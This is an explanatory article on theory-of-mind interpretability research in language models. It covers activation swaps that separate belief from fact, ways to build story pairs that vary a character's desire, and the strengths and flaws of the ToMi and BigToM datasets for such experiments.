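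Steele and colleagues then looked for the two kinds of belief in the activations. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from examples, to train one eight-dimensional subspace on asserted beliefs and another on derived beliefs, and tested each on the other kind. A transfer score of 1 means that a subspace controls the other kind of answer as well as it controls its own, and 0 means that it does no better than a random subspace.

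In pretrained models without instruction tuning, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. For Qwen2.5-14B, the asserted subspace scored 0.74 on derived beliefs, and the derived subspace scored 0.79 on asserted ones. The gap was larger in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, where the corresponding scores were 0.47 and 0.89. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning strengthens the part of the representation specific to inferring a belief from what a character saw. This effect may be limited to Qwen, since the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model scored about the same in both directions.

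The two subspaces partly overlap. About three of their eight dimensions are related, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 between the best-matched directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The other cosines are below 0.1.

This is good evidence that the shared part isn't a marker for "sees", because the asserted items don't need one. It is weaker evidence that the shared part represents belief, because the predicted answer after each swap is the source text's own color. The subspace might just hold the color the model is about to name.

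### Crossing belief with fact

Steele and colleagues put a belief and a conflicting fact into the same text. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is", where the right answer is "blue", or "In fact the cup is", where the right answer is "red".

Suppose researchers copy something from a source text where the color is green. The table gives the answers to expect under different hypotheses about what they copied. These answers are illustrative, not results.

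| What the copied activations hold | "Anna thinks the cup is" | "In fact the cup is" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | blue | red |
| Anna's belief | green | red |
| The fact | blue | green |
| A color, with no mark of whose it is | green | green |
| An instruction to report the belief | blue | blue |
| An instruction to report the fact | red | red |

The subspace that holds the color matched the fourth row. When Steele and colleagues trained it on belief answers, it also changed answers about the facts, and when they trained it on factual answers, it also changed answers about beliefs. The average transfer was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 0.03 for random subspaces. With materials instead of colors, it was 0.94 for Qwen2.5-14B. They call this subspace a value slot because it holds a value without marking it as a belief or a fact.

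The model must still distinguish belief from fact somehow, because it answers both questions correctly. Steele and colleagues found the difference at the last token of the question. They copied a small subspace into a question about the cup from a source text about a different object in a different color, presented either as someone's belief or as a fact. The model should answer with the source's color if the subspace carried a color, and with one of the cup's own two colors if it selected between belief and fact.

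It selected. Take the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the fact, "red". After a swap from a text about a belief that some other object is green, the answer became "blue". That is neither the original answer nor the source's, so it is a much more telling result than the transfer between asserted and derived beliefs. The swap worked on all 90 test items for each model, in both directions, and the source's color never appeared. (Removing the subspace from an ordinary run also disrupted the answers.)

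Each model uses different subspaces to select the belief and to select the fact. Substituting one subspace for the other recovered at most 28% of the effect in any model, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo 2. One check failed in the Qwen models, where copying the belief selector into a question already about a belief disrupted some of the answers when it should have changed nothing.

The experiments also tested beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace trained on ordinary beliefs transferred to these nested ones with a score of 0.90, and the reverse transfer scored 1.00. In Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had their own selector. Each result comes from a single model.

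### What an uncrossed pair misses

If the same study included only asserted beliefs and only the question about what Anna thinks, the color subspace would change nearly every answer as predicted, and it would be natural to call it the model's representation of Anna's belief. The data would not show that the subspace changes answers about the facts just as well. The selector would also go unnoticed, because every question would be about a belief.

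Stories in which the character is always right have a similar problem, because a classifier that detected facts would give the same results as one that detected the character's beliefs. Zhu and colleagues gave each statement about the milk two labels, one for whether it is true according to Noor and one for whether it is actually true. The labels match when she sees the swap and differ when she doesn't. Using both kinds of story, the researchers found that many more of Mistral's attention heads (the units that draw on earlier tokens) carried information about the facts than about her beliefs.

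The Noor pair with "oat" and "almond" exchanged needs one more change to pass this test. In the base story, Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, but it actually holds almond milk. Copying "almond milk" from the source story should change the answer about her belief. The answer about the facts is already "almond milk", so it would stay the same whether the copied value was marked as her belief or unmarked. If she instead believes in the source story that the pitcher holds soy milk, copying her belief should leave the answer about the facts at "almond milk", while copying an unmarked value should change it to "soy milk".

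A model's activations can contain information about a belief even when a search of one subspace fails to find it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a simple classifier used the activations at a color word to classify the color as part of a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy, although the subspace that controls the answer doesn't carry that distinction.

Steele and colleagues measured only which color the model names. They didn't ask it what Anna would do, so their results don't show whether it combines the color it selects as her belief with what she wants.

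## Changing a character's desire

In the causal model of the character, an arrow runs from percept to belief, so a writer can change what Noor believes by changing what she sees. Desire has no incoming arrow, so a writer has to state what she wants or let the reader infer it from what she does.

Inferring a desire from an action requires some idea of the character's beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If Noor serves the drink, she may want oat milk and believe the pitcher holds it, or want almond milk and believe the pitcher holds that.

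Readers revise the desires they attribute to a character in this way. In *Theory of Mind in the Wild*, adults accepted or rejected possible explanations of a character's search, including that the character wanted a distracter object instead of the target. They accepted this explanation 51.4% of the time when the character approached the distracter and 15.5% of the time in the comparison condition.

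### An edit that breaks the story

The obvious way to change Noor's desire is to change only the customer's order, from oat milk to almond milk. In the new story, a customer asks for almond milk. Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk and believes that it holds oat milk. A coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk without Noor seeing.

Noor now pours the wrong milk for no reason. The coworker's swap accidentally gives her the milk she wants, so the remark about not hearing the order no longer explains it. Noor wants almond milk and believes she has oat milk, so by the equations she should refill the pitcher. But if she were going to act on that mismatch, she wouldn't have poured oat milk in the first place. A model that answers "serve" may have failed to track her desire, or it may have reasonably inferred that she doesn't care which milk she uses.

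Exchanging "oat" and "almond" throughout keeps the story coherent, but it changes her belief along with her desire.

### A desire that arrives late

The edit fails because Noor has already acted on the desire by the time the story ends. It works better if the desire comes after all the other events:

> Noor fills a blue pitcher with oat milk, a white one with almond milk and a red one with soy milk. She closes the lids and goes to the counter. While she is there, a coworker empties the pitchers and puts soy milk in the blue one, oat milk in the white one and almond milk in the red one. Noor does not see this. A customer asks her for a cappuccino with oat milk, and she goes back to make it.

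The readout is "Which pitcher does Noor pick up first?" Changing "oat" to "almond" in the customer's order changes the right answer from blue to white. Every sentence still makes sense because Noor filled all three pitchers before she knew what anyone would order. A model that used the pitchers' actual contents instead of her beliefs would answer white for oat milk and red for almond milk.

One easy check is to ask what Noor believes is in the blue pitcher. The answer should be "oat milk" in both versions, which would confirm that the edit did not change her belief. Another easy check is to add a second customer, who orders from the coworker, and change only that customer's order between versions. Noor's choice should stay the same. If copying activations from this control changes her choice, the activations may encode the last milk mentioned rather than the milk she wants.

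When only the order changes, the predicted answer after a swap (white) is also the source story's answer, so it is weak evidence. A second source story avoids this problem by having Noor put almond milk in the blue pitcher, soy milk in the white one and oat milk in the red one, while the customer orders almond milk. She picks up the blue pitcher in both this story and the base story. If researchers copy only her desire into the base story, she should pick up the white pitcher, because she thinks it holds the almond milk. If they copy only her beliefs, she should pick up the red one. One question about her action is therefore enough to distinguish the two cases, whereas the story with two milks needs a second question. However, the new pair differs in belief as well as desire, so researchers would want to use both pairs.

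### Working back from an action

Inverse planning is a formal account of how an observer infers mental states from behavior. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set it out in 2009 for inferring goals, and a 2017 paper by Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended it to beliefs, desires and percepts together. The observer assumes that people choose actions that suit their beliefs and desires, and then applies Bayes' rule to run that assumption backwards:

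$$P(b, d \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\,P(b)\,P(d)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $b$ the belief and $d$ the desire. The planning term, $P(a \mid b, d)$, is the probability that someone with this belief and desire would act this way. The other two terms are how likely the observer thought the belief and the desire were before seeing the action, treating the two as independent.

Suppose Noor serves the drink 90% of the time when her belief matches her desire and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that all four combinations of oat and almond start out equally likely. When an observer sees her serve it, the two matching combinations rise to 45% each and the other two fall to 5% each. Each belief and each desire is still 50% likely. The observer has learned that her belief and desire probably match, but not which milk either one is about.

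An observer who knows either a character's belief or her desire can mostly infer the other from her action. If the observer is 95% sure that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk and then sees her serve the drink, the observer can be 86% sure that she wants oat milk.

The same calculation explains the broken edit. Suppose the order is for almond milk, the story doesn't state Noor's belief, and she serves what she has poured. She then most likely (90%) believes it is almond milk. A reader who infers this has changed her belief to fit the new desire, so the two stories no longer differ in desire alone. In the version with three pitchers, nothing she does between the order and the question would force a reader to revise Noor's belief.

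People find this backward inference hard even when they know the desire. Gandhi and colleagues gave readers a character's desire and action and asked what the character believed. They were right on 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions. GPT-4 got both versions right for only 40% of stories, far below its score on forward inference from percept to belief. Actions therefore don't reliably show a model what a character wants, so it is safer to state the desire.

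### Wanting and avoiding

Psychologists have mostly varied desire by having a character want an object or want to avoid it. In *Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection*, Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) told four- and five-year-olds about Sally, who wants to put a piece of fish in one of two boxes. One box has a sick kitten in it, and Sally doesn't want the kitten to eat the fish because that would make it sicker. While she fetches the fish, the kitten crawls into the other box. Sally sees this in one version of the story but not in the other. The experimenter then asks which box she will take the fish to.

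If she saw the kitten move, she will go to the box it left. If she didn't, she will avoid that box and take the fish to the kitten.

All 34 children had already passed the standard Sally test. Of the 17 who heard the true-belief version, 94% answered correctly, compared with 12% of the 17 who heard the false-belief version. The children in the false-belief group could say where Sally thought the kitten was, though a few had to hear the story again first. So they knew her belief and her desire but failed to combine them.

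Leslie and colleagues explain this with shifts of attention. The child's attention starts at the kitten's real location and has to shift away once because Sally's belief is false and once because Sally wants to avoid the kitten. The two shifts have to cancel out, which is harder than making either one alone.

They also tested whether the word "not" was the problem. In another story, a boy wants to give a bone to "the dog that does not have spots", and the dogs switch houses while he is away. All 16 children in this experiment predicted his action correctly, but only 8 of them did so for Sally and the kitten. The negative wording caused no trouble when the children could simply keep track of the white dog. (The gap between 12% and 50% on the same kitten story suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot between small groups.)

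The wording of the question also mattered. When the experimenter asked another 16 children where Sally would first try to put the fish, 13 answered correctly. Researchers should therefore word the question identically for both stories in a pair.

These experiments support the claim that belief and desire interact, but they don't include a minimal pair for desire. Only the belief varies within the kitten story. The comparison between wanting and avoiding relies on a different story, in which Sally looks for a marble, so the object and her reasons also change.

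### One changed word

Apperly, Warren and colleagues (2011), in *Developmental Continuity in Theory of Mind*, gave short computer tasks to 83 children aged 6 to 11 and 20 adults, all old enough to pass tasks with every combination of belief and desire. Participants found false beliefs harder than true ones, and desires to avoid something harder than desires to get it, as measured by both errors and response times. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, found the same order of difficulty in 59 children aged 5 to 8, using stories that required reasoning about one character's view of another's mind.

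A later task of this type comes close to a minimal pair. *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech* (Boux and Pulvermüller, 2023) showed 26 adults three statements in random order. One gave the real location of a food, such as donuts in a red box. Another gave a man's belief about the location, for example that the donuts were in a blue box. The third gave his attitude to the food, such as "He likes donuts".

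The participants then chose which box he would open. Changing "likes" to "hates" changes the answer from blue to red, while the facts and the belief stay the same. On a third of the trials, participants instead had to say where the food really was, so they couldn't ignore the first statement.

The statistical model that Boux and Pulvermüller fitted to the response times implies these typical values, averaged over sessions with real and sham brain stimulation:

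| | He likes donuts | He hates donuts |
|---|---|---|
| He is right about the box | 510 ms | 700 ms |
| He is wrong about the box | 720 ms | 800 ms |

Changing that one word slows responses, especially when the belief is true. If language models show a similar pattern in their errors, they will often get one story in such a pair right and the other wrong. Researchers who drop these mixed pairs, as Mueller and colleagues do, would then lose much of their data, and should report accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of belief and desire.

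Using "hates" causes two other problems. A person who hates donuts has no obvious reason to open either box, whereas Sally needs somewhere to put the fish. The word is also negative, so copying activations from the "hates" version might transfer general negative sentiment. Stories about choosing between two wanted objects, such as the one with three pitchers, avoid both problems.

### A desire the reader would not guess

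Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) used two objects in this way in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, with children too young for stories. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of 159 children aged about 14 or 18 months. She showed pleasure at one food and disgust at the other, using nearly the same words each time. Then she held out her hand halfway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Both foods were in plain view, so no false belief was involved.

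Nearly all the children (93%) preferred the crackers. In the matched condition the experimenter liked the crackers too, and in the mismatched condition she liked the broccoli. Many children gave her nothing, including 68% of the younger group and 30% of the older one. The results for those who did give her something were:

| Age | She liked the crackers | She liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% correct | 13% correct |
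| 18 months | 76% correct | 69% correct |

The younger children's 13% is one child out of eight, so the exact number means little. But the two age groups would have looked equally good in the matched condition alone, because a child who always hands over the crackers answers correctly there.

Stories for language models can have the same weakness. If a character wants what most people want, a model can guess the desire from its training text without keeping track of the character. An unusual desire makes that guess wrong, much as a false belief in the Sally test makes the object's real location the wrong answer. A good set of pairs would include a child who wants broccoli, and would make each object the wanted one equally often.

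*The Functional and Neural Basis of Belief and Desire Reasoning* (Houthuys, 2010) gives a reason to keep this kind of edit separate from "likes"/"hates" edits. Some adults with brain damage had trouble setting aside their own desires, while others had trouble reasoning about avoidance, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. Language models may not have the same separation, but a subspace found with one kind of pair still needs testing on the other.

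Children, at least, understand differing desires more easily than differing beliefs. In *Children’s belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction*, they were correct on 90.3% of tasks about differing desires and 62.3% of tasks about differing beliefs.

### Evidence from language models

BigToM has a desire in every story, but its six main conditions vary what the character perceives or does. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a template with one desire per story and no alternative. The template does include a question about the desire, with one answer for a character who noticed the event and another for one who didn't. Anyone who wants desire pairs from BigToM has to write the second desire, and would often run into the problem with Noor's order, because the character usually acts on the desire early in the story.

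Other researchers have asked models to state desires. Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, had models write down the character's percept, belief and desire before predicting the action. With this method, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered BigToM's action questions correctly in both versions of 69.5% of stories, compared with 32% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The desire was the same in both versions, so the gain could have come from any of the three steps. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) has a model list several possible sets of belief, desire and intention behind a single remark, which at least allows for the ambiguity that inverse planning describes.

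Muchovej and colleagues varied desires along with beliefs, but they recorded only GPT-4o's predictions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a network with an editable desire channel, but that network doesn't take stories as input.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports activation swaps that target an action, though it is the model's own choice of action as an agent and not a character's. From the last 12 or so tokens of the model's reasoning, a classifier could predict fairly well how decisively it favored one action (a rank correlation of 0.77). Changing the action was much harder:

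- Adding a direction associated with the target action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction.
- Replacing a low-dimensional subspace with the one from another run never produced the intended change.
- Replacing everything in those tokens did so for 20.8% of pairs at the best layer.

A desire experiment that measures an action could fail in the same way. If copying a subspace doesn't change the model's prediction that Noor reaches for the blue pitcher, the subspace may not carry her desire, or the model may have computed the action elsewhere. Asking "Which milk does Noor want?" after copying the same subspace would help distinguish these explanations.

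None of these studies copies activations between two stories that differ only in what a character wants. Steele and colleagues changed beliefs and facts, and the CausalToM experiments by Prakash and colleagues also concern beliefs. These studies are good evidence of how some models track what a character thinks, but they don't show whether those models represent what the character wants in a form that can be copied between stories.

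## Generating pairs: ToMi and BigToM

Prakash and colleagues used 160 story pairs to find and check a subspace, and writing that many by hand is slow. Two public datasets, ToMi and BigToM, contain many stories. A short program generated the ToMi stories by inserting names and objects into fixed sentences, and GPT-4 generated the BigToM stories from a template. Researchers made both datasets to test whether models answer questions about beliefs correctly, so the stories need some adapting before they can serve as pairs for swapping activations.

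### A rule that ignores the characters

ToMi improves on an earlier dataset known as ToM-bAbI, which Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018). ToM-bAbI has three types of story. Suppose Sally and Anne are in the kitchen, where there is a ball in a basket:

- **True belief:** Anne moves the ball to a box while Sally is there.
- **False belief:** Sally leaves, and then Anne moves the ball.
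- **Second-order false belief:** Sally leaves, Anne moves the ball and leaves too, and Sally comes back. Sally now knows where the ball is, but Anne doesn't know that she knows.

Each type has four questions, with these answers:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the ball at the beginning? | basket | basket | basket |
| Where is the ball really? | box | box | box |
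| Where will Sally look for the ball? | box | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the ball? | box | basket | basket |

In the second-order story, Sally learns where the ball is just by walking in. Nematzadeh and colleagues assume that every container is transparent, because a sentence about Sally looking inside one would reveal the type of story. But the stories don't say this, and a reader who imagines an ordinary closed box could reasonably expect her to look in the basket. For swapping activations, it is safer to leave out stories in which someone comes back.

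Le, Boureau and Nickel showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019) that a few simple rules answer every ToM-bAbI question correctly. For "Where will Sally look for the ball?", the rule is:

1. If the word "exited" doesn't appear after the sentence that first locates the ball, name the ball's last container.
2. If it does, name the container the ball was in just before the last "exited".

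For the question about what Anne thinks, the rule uses the first "exited" instead of the last. The rule doesn't depend on who left. It works because ToM-bAbI builds each type of story from one strict template, so the position of "exited" reveals the answer.

The small neural networks that Le and colleagues trained on ToM-bAbI scored between 90.7% and 100%. Nematzadeh and colleagues had reported that networks of the same kinds failed, and the two groups found no clear reason for the difference. An activation experiment on these stories would have the same weakness as the scores, because a subspace that held "the container before the last exit" would pass every test for Sally's belief.

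### How ToMi builds a story

ToMi uses one random generator for all three types of story. Le and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

1. Choose two rooms, an object, two containers and two characters. Decide at random which character will leave (here Sally) and which will move the object (here Anne).
2. Have both characters enter the first room, and state which container the object is in.
3. Flip a coin. On heads, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, in random order. On tails, shuffle one move and two changes of room. Sally may then come back or go to the other room, and sometimes Anne leaves as well.
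4. Insert distractors at random places. A third character may enter or leave, and up to two sentences may give someone's opinion, such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen".
5. Keep the story if the dataset still needs more of its type. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

The last step requires knowing what type of story the program has just written. A part of the program called the oracle records each character's beliefs as the story unfolds, including beliefs about the other character's beliefs. This record is the most useful part of ToMi for building pairs because it gives the value of the belief variable for any story the program can write.

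ToMi has six questions about each story: where the object is, where it was at the beginning, where each of the two characters will look, and where each thinks the other will look. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers all six correctly. The rules that solved ToM-bAbI give the right answer to 77.5% of ToMi's questions, but they get all six right for only 36.5% of the stories. They fail partly because the third character can leave too, and because each story now has a question about Anne, who never misses the move.

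The opinion sentences don't affect any answer, though they look like statements of desire. The questions about where someone will look presuppose that the person wants the object. ToMi therefore has no pairs that differ in desire.

### Repairs to the labels and the containers

Some of ToMi's answers were wrong. Arodi and Cheung report in *Textual Time Travel* (2021) that the oracle failed to update beliefs about beliefs when a character left before the move and when a character who had left entered a different room. In one story, Liam leaves the bedroom before Hunter moves a pineapple from a green cupboard to a blue pantry. According to ToMi's answer, Liam thinks Hunter will search the blue pantry, although Liam never learns of the move. Arodi and Cheung fixed the oracle and generated 1,000 new stories. A swap experiment uses the oracle's answers as its predictions, so with the original labels,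 a successful swap could have counted as a failure.

Although the stories in the corrected test set are balanced, only 424 of its 1,995 questions about where a character will look involve a false belief. This is because even in a false-belief story, Sally is wrong about where the object is but Anne is right. A random sample of these questions will mostly contain ones that a model can answer by naming the object's real location.

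The other problem is that ToMi's stories specify which container an object is in, but not which room the container is in. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters with 20 people in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023). In their story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people agreed. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan could see it.

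So changing two nouns changed the belief most readers attributed to Ethan, even though the oracle's record stayed the same. This matters for pairs because swapping containers between two stories seems harmless. Sclar and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard" each time an object appears in a container or moves to one.

Wilf, Lee and colleagues used the repaired stories in *Think Twice* (2023). When they asked where a character would look, models sometimes named the room instead of the container. Listing the two containers as answer options solved this problem. An unfinished sentence such as "Sally will look for the ball in the" has the same problem, since "kitchen" is also a plausible next word.

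### The same sentences in a different order

ToMi can produce a pair that uses exactly the same words. Both stories begin like this:

> Sally entered the kitchen. Anne entered the kitchen. The basket is in the kitchen. The box is in the kitchen. The ball is in the basket.

They then end differently:

| Base story | Source story |
|---|---|
| Sally exited the kitchen. | Anne moved the ball to the box. |
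| Anne moved the ball to the box. | Sally exited the kitchen. |

When the coin in step 3 comes up heads, the generator shuffles these two sentences, so either ending could occur in ToMi, apart from the sentences about the containers. Le and colleagues don't supply the two orders as a pair, but a researcher can make one by keeping the names and objects the same and writing out both orders.

At the end of both stories, the ball is in the box, Anne is in the kitchen and Sally is somewhere else. Neither story mentions seeing, believing or failing to notice anything. The two stories also have the same number of tokens, so every word of the question is in the same position in both runs. In the Noor pair, the positions differ because "does not see" is longer than "sees".

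The disadvantage is that the order of events changes. The base story ends with the ball moving, and the source story ends with Sally leaving. Activations copied from the last few words of the story would therefore come from different sentences. More seriously, the rule that solved ToM-bAbI gives the right answer about Sally in both stories:

| Question | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the ball? | basket | box |
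| Where will Anne look for the ball? | box | box |
| Where is the ball really? | box | box |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the ball? | basket | box |
| *The rule's answer to either "look" question* | *basket* | *box* |

The question about Anne helps show whether the model uses the rule, because her belief is the same in both stories but the rule's answer changes. If researchers copy activations for Sally's belief from the source story to the base story, the answer about Sally should change to "box", and the answer about Anne should stay the same. It is better to run the swap in the other direction too. The answer about Sally should then change from "box" to "basket". If the subspace held the rule's answer, the model would also say that Anne will look in the basket.

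A third character, Ben, provides another control. If Ben leaves instead of Sally, either before or after the move, the order of events changes in the same way, but Sally sees the move in both stories. A swap between these two stories should leave the answer about Sally as "box".

In the pair, Anne's belief about Sally changes whenever Sally's belief does. Separating the two beliefs requires the type of story in which Sally comes back, and the text must state the assumption about transparent containers.

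Reordering also makes Sally's belief true in one story and false in the other. To avoid this, researchers can have her leave before the move in both stories and change only where the ball starts, for example from the basket to a bag. If both stories begin by stating that the basket, the bag and the box are in the kitchen, the word "bag" also appears in the base story, so the model can answer "bag" after a swap.

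### BigToM's template

ToMi covers only the locations of objects. BigToM applies the same idea of a false belief to spoiled food, bad weather, broken equipment and much else. Gandhi and colleagues began with a causal graph of a character's mind and turned it into a list of variables. GPT-4 then filled in each variable with exactly one sentence. For Mei, the pearl diver, the main ones are:

| Variable | Content |
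|---|---|
| Context | Mei dives for pearls in a Japanese village. |
| Desire | She wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother. |
| Initial percept | She spots a promising oyster. |
| Initial belief | She believes it has a pearl in it. |
| Causal event | An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty. |
| Percept of the event | She notices this, or she doesn't. |
| Action | She searches for another oyster, or she dives for this one. |
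| Random event | Some colorful fish swim past. |
| Percept of the random event | She sees the fish, or she doesn't. |

GPT-4 also wrote the questions and their answers. Gandhi and colleagues gave it three complete examples and asked for uncommon names and varied settings. They also told it not to mention the character in the sentence about the causal event, or the character's belief in the sentence about the initial percept. When they tried GPT-3.5 instead, the stories contained too many mistakes, even with added steps in which the model checked and revised its work.

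A story is then just a selection of these sentences in a fixed order. Most of BigToM's conditions come from combining four choices:

- **The inference.** A forward belief question gives the percept and asks for the belief. A forward action question gives the percept and asks for the action. A backward belief question leaves out the percept, gives the action and asks for the belief.
- **The version.** The character has a true belief or a false one.
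- **The initial belief.** The story states it or leaves it out.
- **The event.** It changes the object, or it is the random event and changes nothing.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. In the 25th condition, the story stops before the event and the question is what the character believes at that point, which checks whether a model can make the easiest inference. With 200 filled-in templates, the 25 conditions give 5,000 test items.

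Stating the initial belief in the story affected GPT-4's accuracy in 2023. On backward belief questions, it raised accuracy on false-belief versions from 53% to 77% and lowered it on true-belief versions from 86% to 62%. In both cases, GPT-4 chose the stated belief more often. On forward action questions, accuracy on false-belief versions rose from 81% to 92%. A pair should therefore include the sentence in both stories or in neither, so that its effect isn't mixed with the effect of changing the percept.

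### Checks on the stories

Two of BigToM's authors each read the items from 100 templates, or half the dataset. One judged that 92% of the items followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96% did. Both gave the stories an average rating of just over 4.3 out of 5 for how well they tested what they were supposed to.

Gandhi and colleagues also paid 200 people to rate 200 BigToM items alongside 50 from SocialIQa, a large crowd-written set of questions about social situations, and 50 that researchers had written for earlier studies. Participants rated how understandable each item was, whether the question and answers made sense, and whether the right answer was unambiguous. On average, BigToM scored 1.15 points higher than SocialIQa and 0.26 points higher than the researchers' items.

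These are good results for a test of single questions. But nobody rated whether two versions of a story differ in only one respect, which is what matters for a pair. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of items contain errors of common sense, and some published items have flaws that would matter more in a swap than in an ordinary test:

- Isabela, a baker, "unknowingly" picks up flour instead of powdered sugar. The word is in the sentence about the event, which also appears in the true-belief version.
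- Juan, a chef, buys tomatoes "which he believes are ripe". This is in a story that isn't supposed to state his initial belief.
- Naveen, another baker, is in a control story in which a street musician performs. The question still asks whether he believes a power outage has affected his oven, although the story never mentions an outage.

The last flaw probably affects many of the control stories, because they reuse the question written for the causal event. Researchers should write a more neutral question, such as "What does Naveen think about the oven?", before using these stories in a swap.

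BigToM's published scores are out of date. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered 19% of the false-belief action questions correctly, the first version of Claude 28%, and GPT-4 81%. *Think Twice* notes that GPT-4 may have scored well partly because it wrote the stories, though it did about as well on a second set that Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write. In January 2026, *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* reported that much smaller open models, with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters, were close to perfect on everything except backward inference. This helps with swapping, because researchers who drop every pair the model gets wrong will now lose few of the forward pairs.

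### Probes trained on the two versions

BigToM's two versions supplied the training data for the simple classifiers, or probes, that Zhu and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took the forward belief stories without a stated initial belief, added a statement to the end of each, and trained one probe per attention head and label on the activations at the last token. Noor's story gives four texts:

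| Last sentence of the story | Added statement | True according to Noor? | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| She sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| She does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| She does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

The last column is easy to predict without understanding the story. The event always replaces the old state with a new one, so a statement is true whenever it names the new state. The best head predicted this column with 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits.

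The column for Noor is harder to predict, and the best head reached 78.3%. Neither the last sentence nor the statement predicts this column on its own, since each is followed equally often by "yes" and "no". If a head carried the two pieces of information separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. It would be right every time in one version and half the time in the other. The probe was right on 80.7% of true-belief versions and 76.2% of false-belief versions, so the head probably combines what Noor saw with what the statement says.

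That combination might still be the shortcut based on "sees" and "does not see" rather than a belief. The false-belief versions also contain a negation and are slightly longer. Such differences could matter, because Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that probes for truth often respond to surrounding sentences that shouldn't affect whether a statement is true.

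*CARD* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, describes two checks for probes of this kind. One retrains the probes after adding a clause about being able to see, which only the true-belief captions had, to the false-belief captions. The other trains them on shuffled labels. The probes scored between 91.6% and 100% with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. The shuffled-label check shows that the probes don't succeed just because they can fit any labels, but it can't rule out a wording shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording. Evening out the wording is the more important check for the BigToM probes.

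Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along directions the probes had found. Pushing along the direction for "true according to the protagonist" barely changed accuracy on false-belief questions, which went from 33% to 30%. The direction that doubled accuracy came from a probe trained on both columns at once, and it points toward statements that the protagonist believes but that are false. In the table, this is the row pairing "does not see" with the first milk.

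Two results suggest that this direction isn't only about the words "does not see". It changed answers to backward belief questions, which have no sentence about seeing. It also carried over to ToMi, where it raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction had no such effect.

But the backward results suggest another explanation, a general push toward answering with the object's earlier state. That state is always the false-belief answer, so such a push would raise accuracy on false-belief versions and lower it by a similar amount on true-belief versions. Accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on false-belief versions and fell from 91% to 73% on true-belief versions. On forward belief questions, the gain was much larger than the loss, which fits this explanation less well but doesn't rule it out. A uniform push changes the closest decisions first, and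 those may have been mostly in the false-belief versions.

### Choosing between the generators

| | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| How the two stories can differ | order of two sentences, or one container | "sees" or "does not see" |
| Expected answers | the program's record of beliefs | GPT-4's answer for each version |
| Number of pairs | unlimited | 200 per condition |
| Subject of the belief | where an object is | almost any state of the world |
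| Desires | none stated | one per story |
| Source stories that fit a base story | any with the same containers | mainly the other version of the same story |

ToMi gives researchers more control than BigToM. They can change one event, recompute everyone's beliefs, and ask about several characters after the same swap. ToMi's stories draw their containers from a shared list, so a belief that the ball is in the basket in one story can replace a belief that it is in the box in another. BigToM's stories don't share beliefs in this way, and each belief has only two possible values, so a swap can do little more than change one version's answer to the other's.

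Gandhi and colleagues criticize ToMi for leaving it unclear who can see what, and for testing memory as well as beliefs, because readers must track several people and places. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did much worse on ToMi than on BigToM in 2023. Wilf and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 89% of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly but only 25.5% of ToMi's, which include harder questions about beliefs about beliefs. Researchers who swap activations can make ToMi easier by leaving out its distractors, which are unnecessary with better controls.

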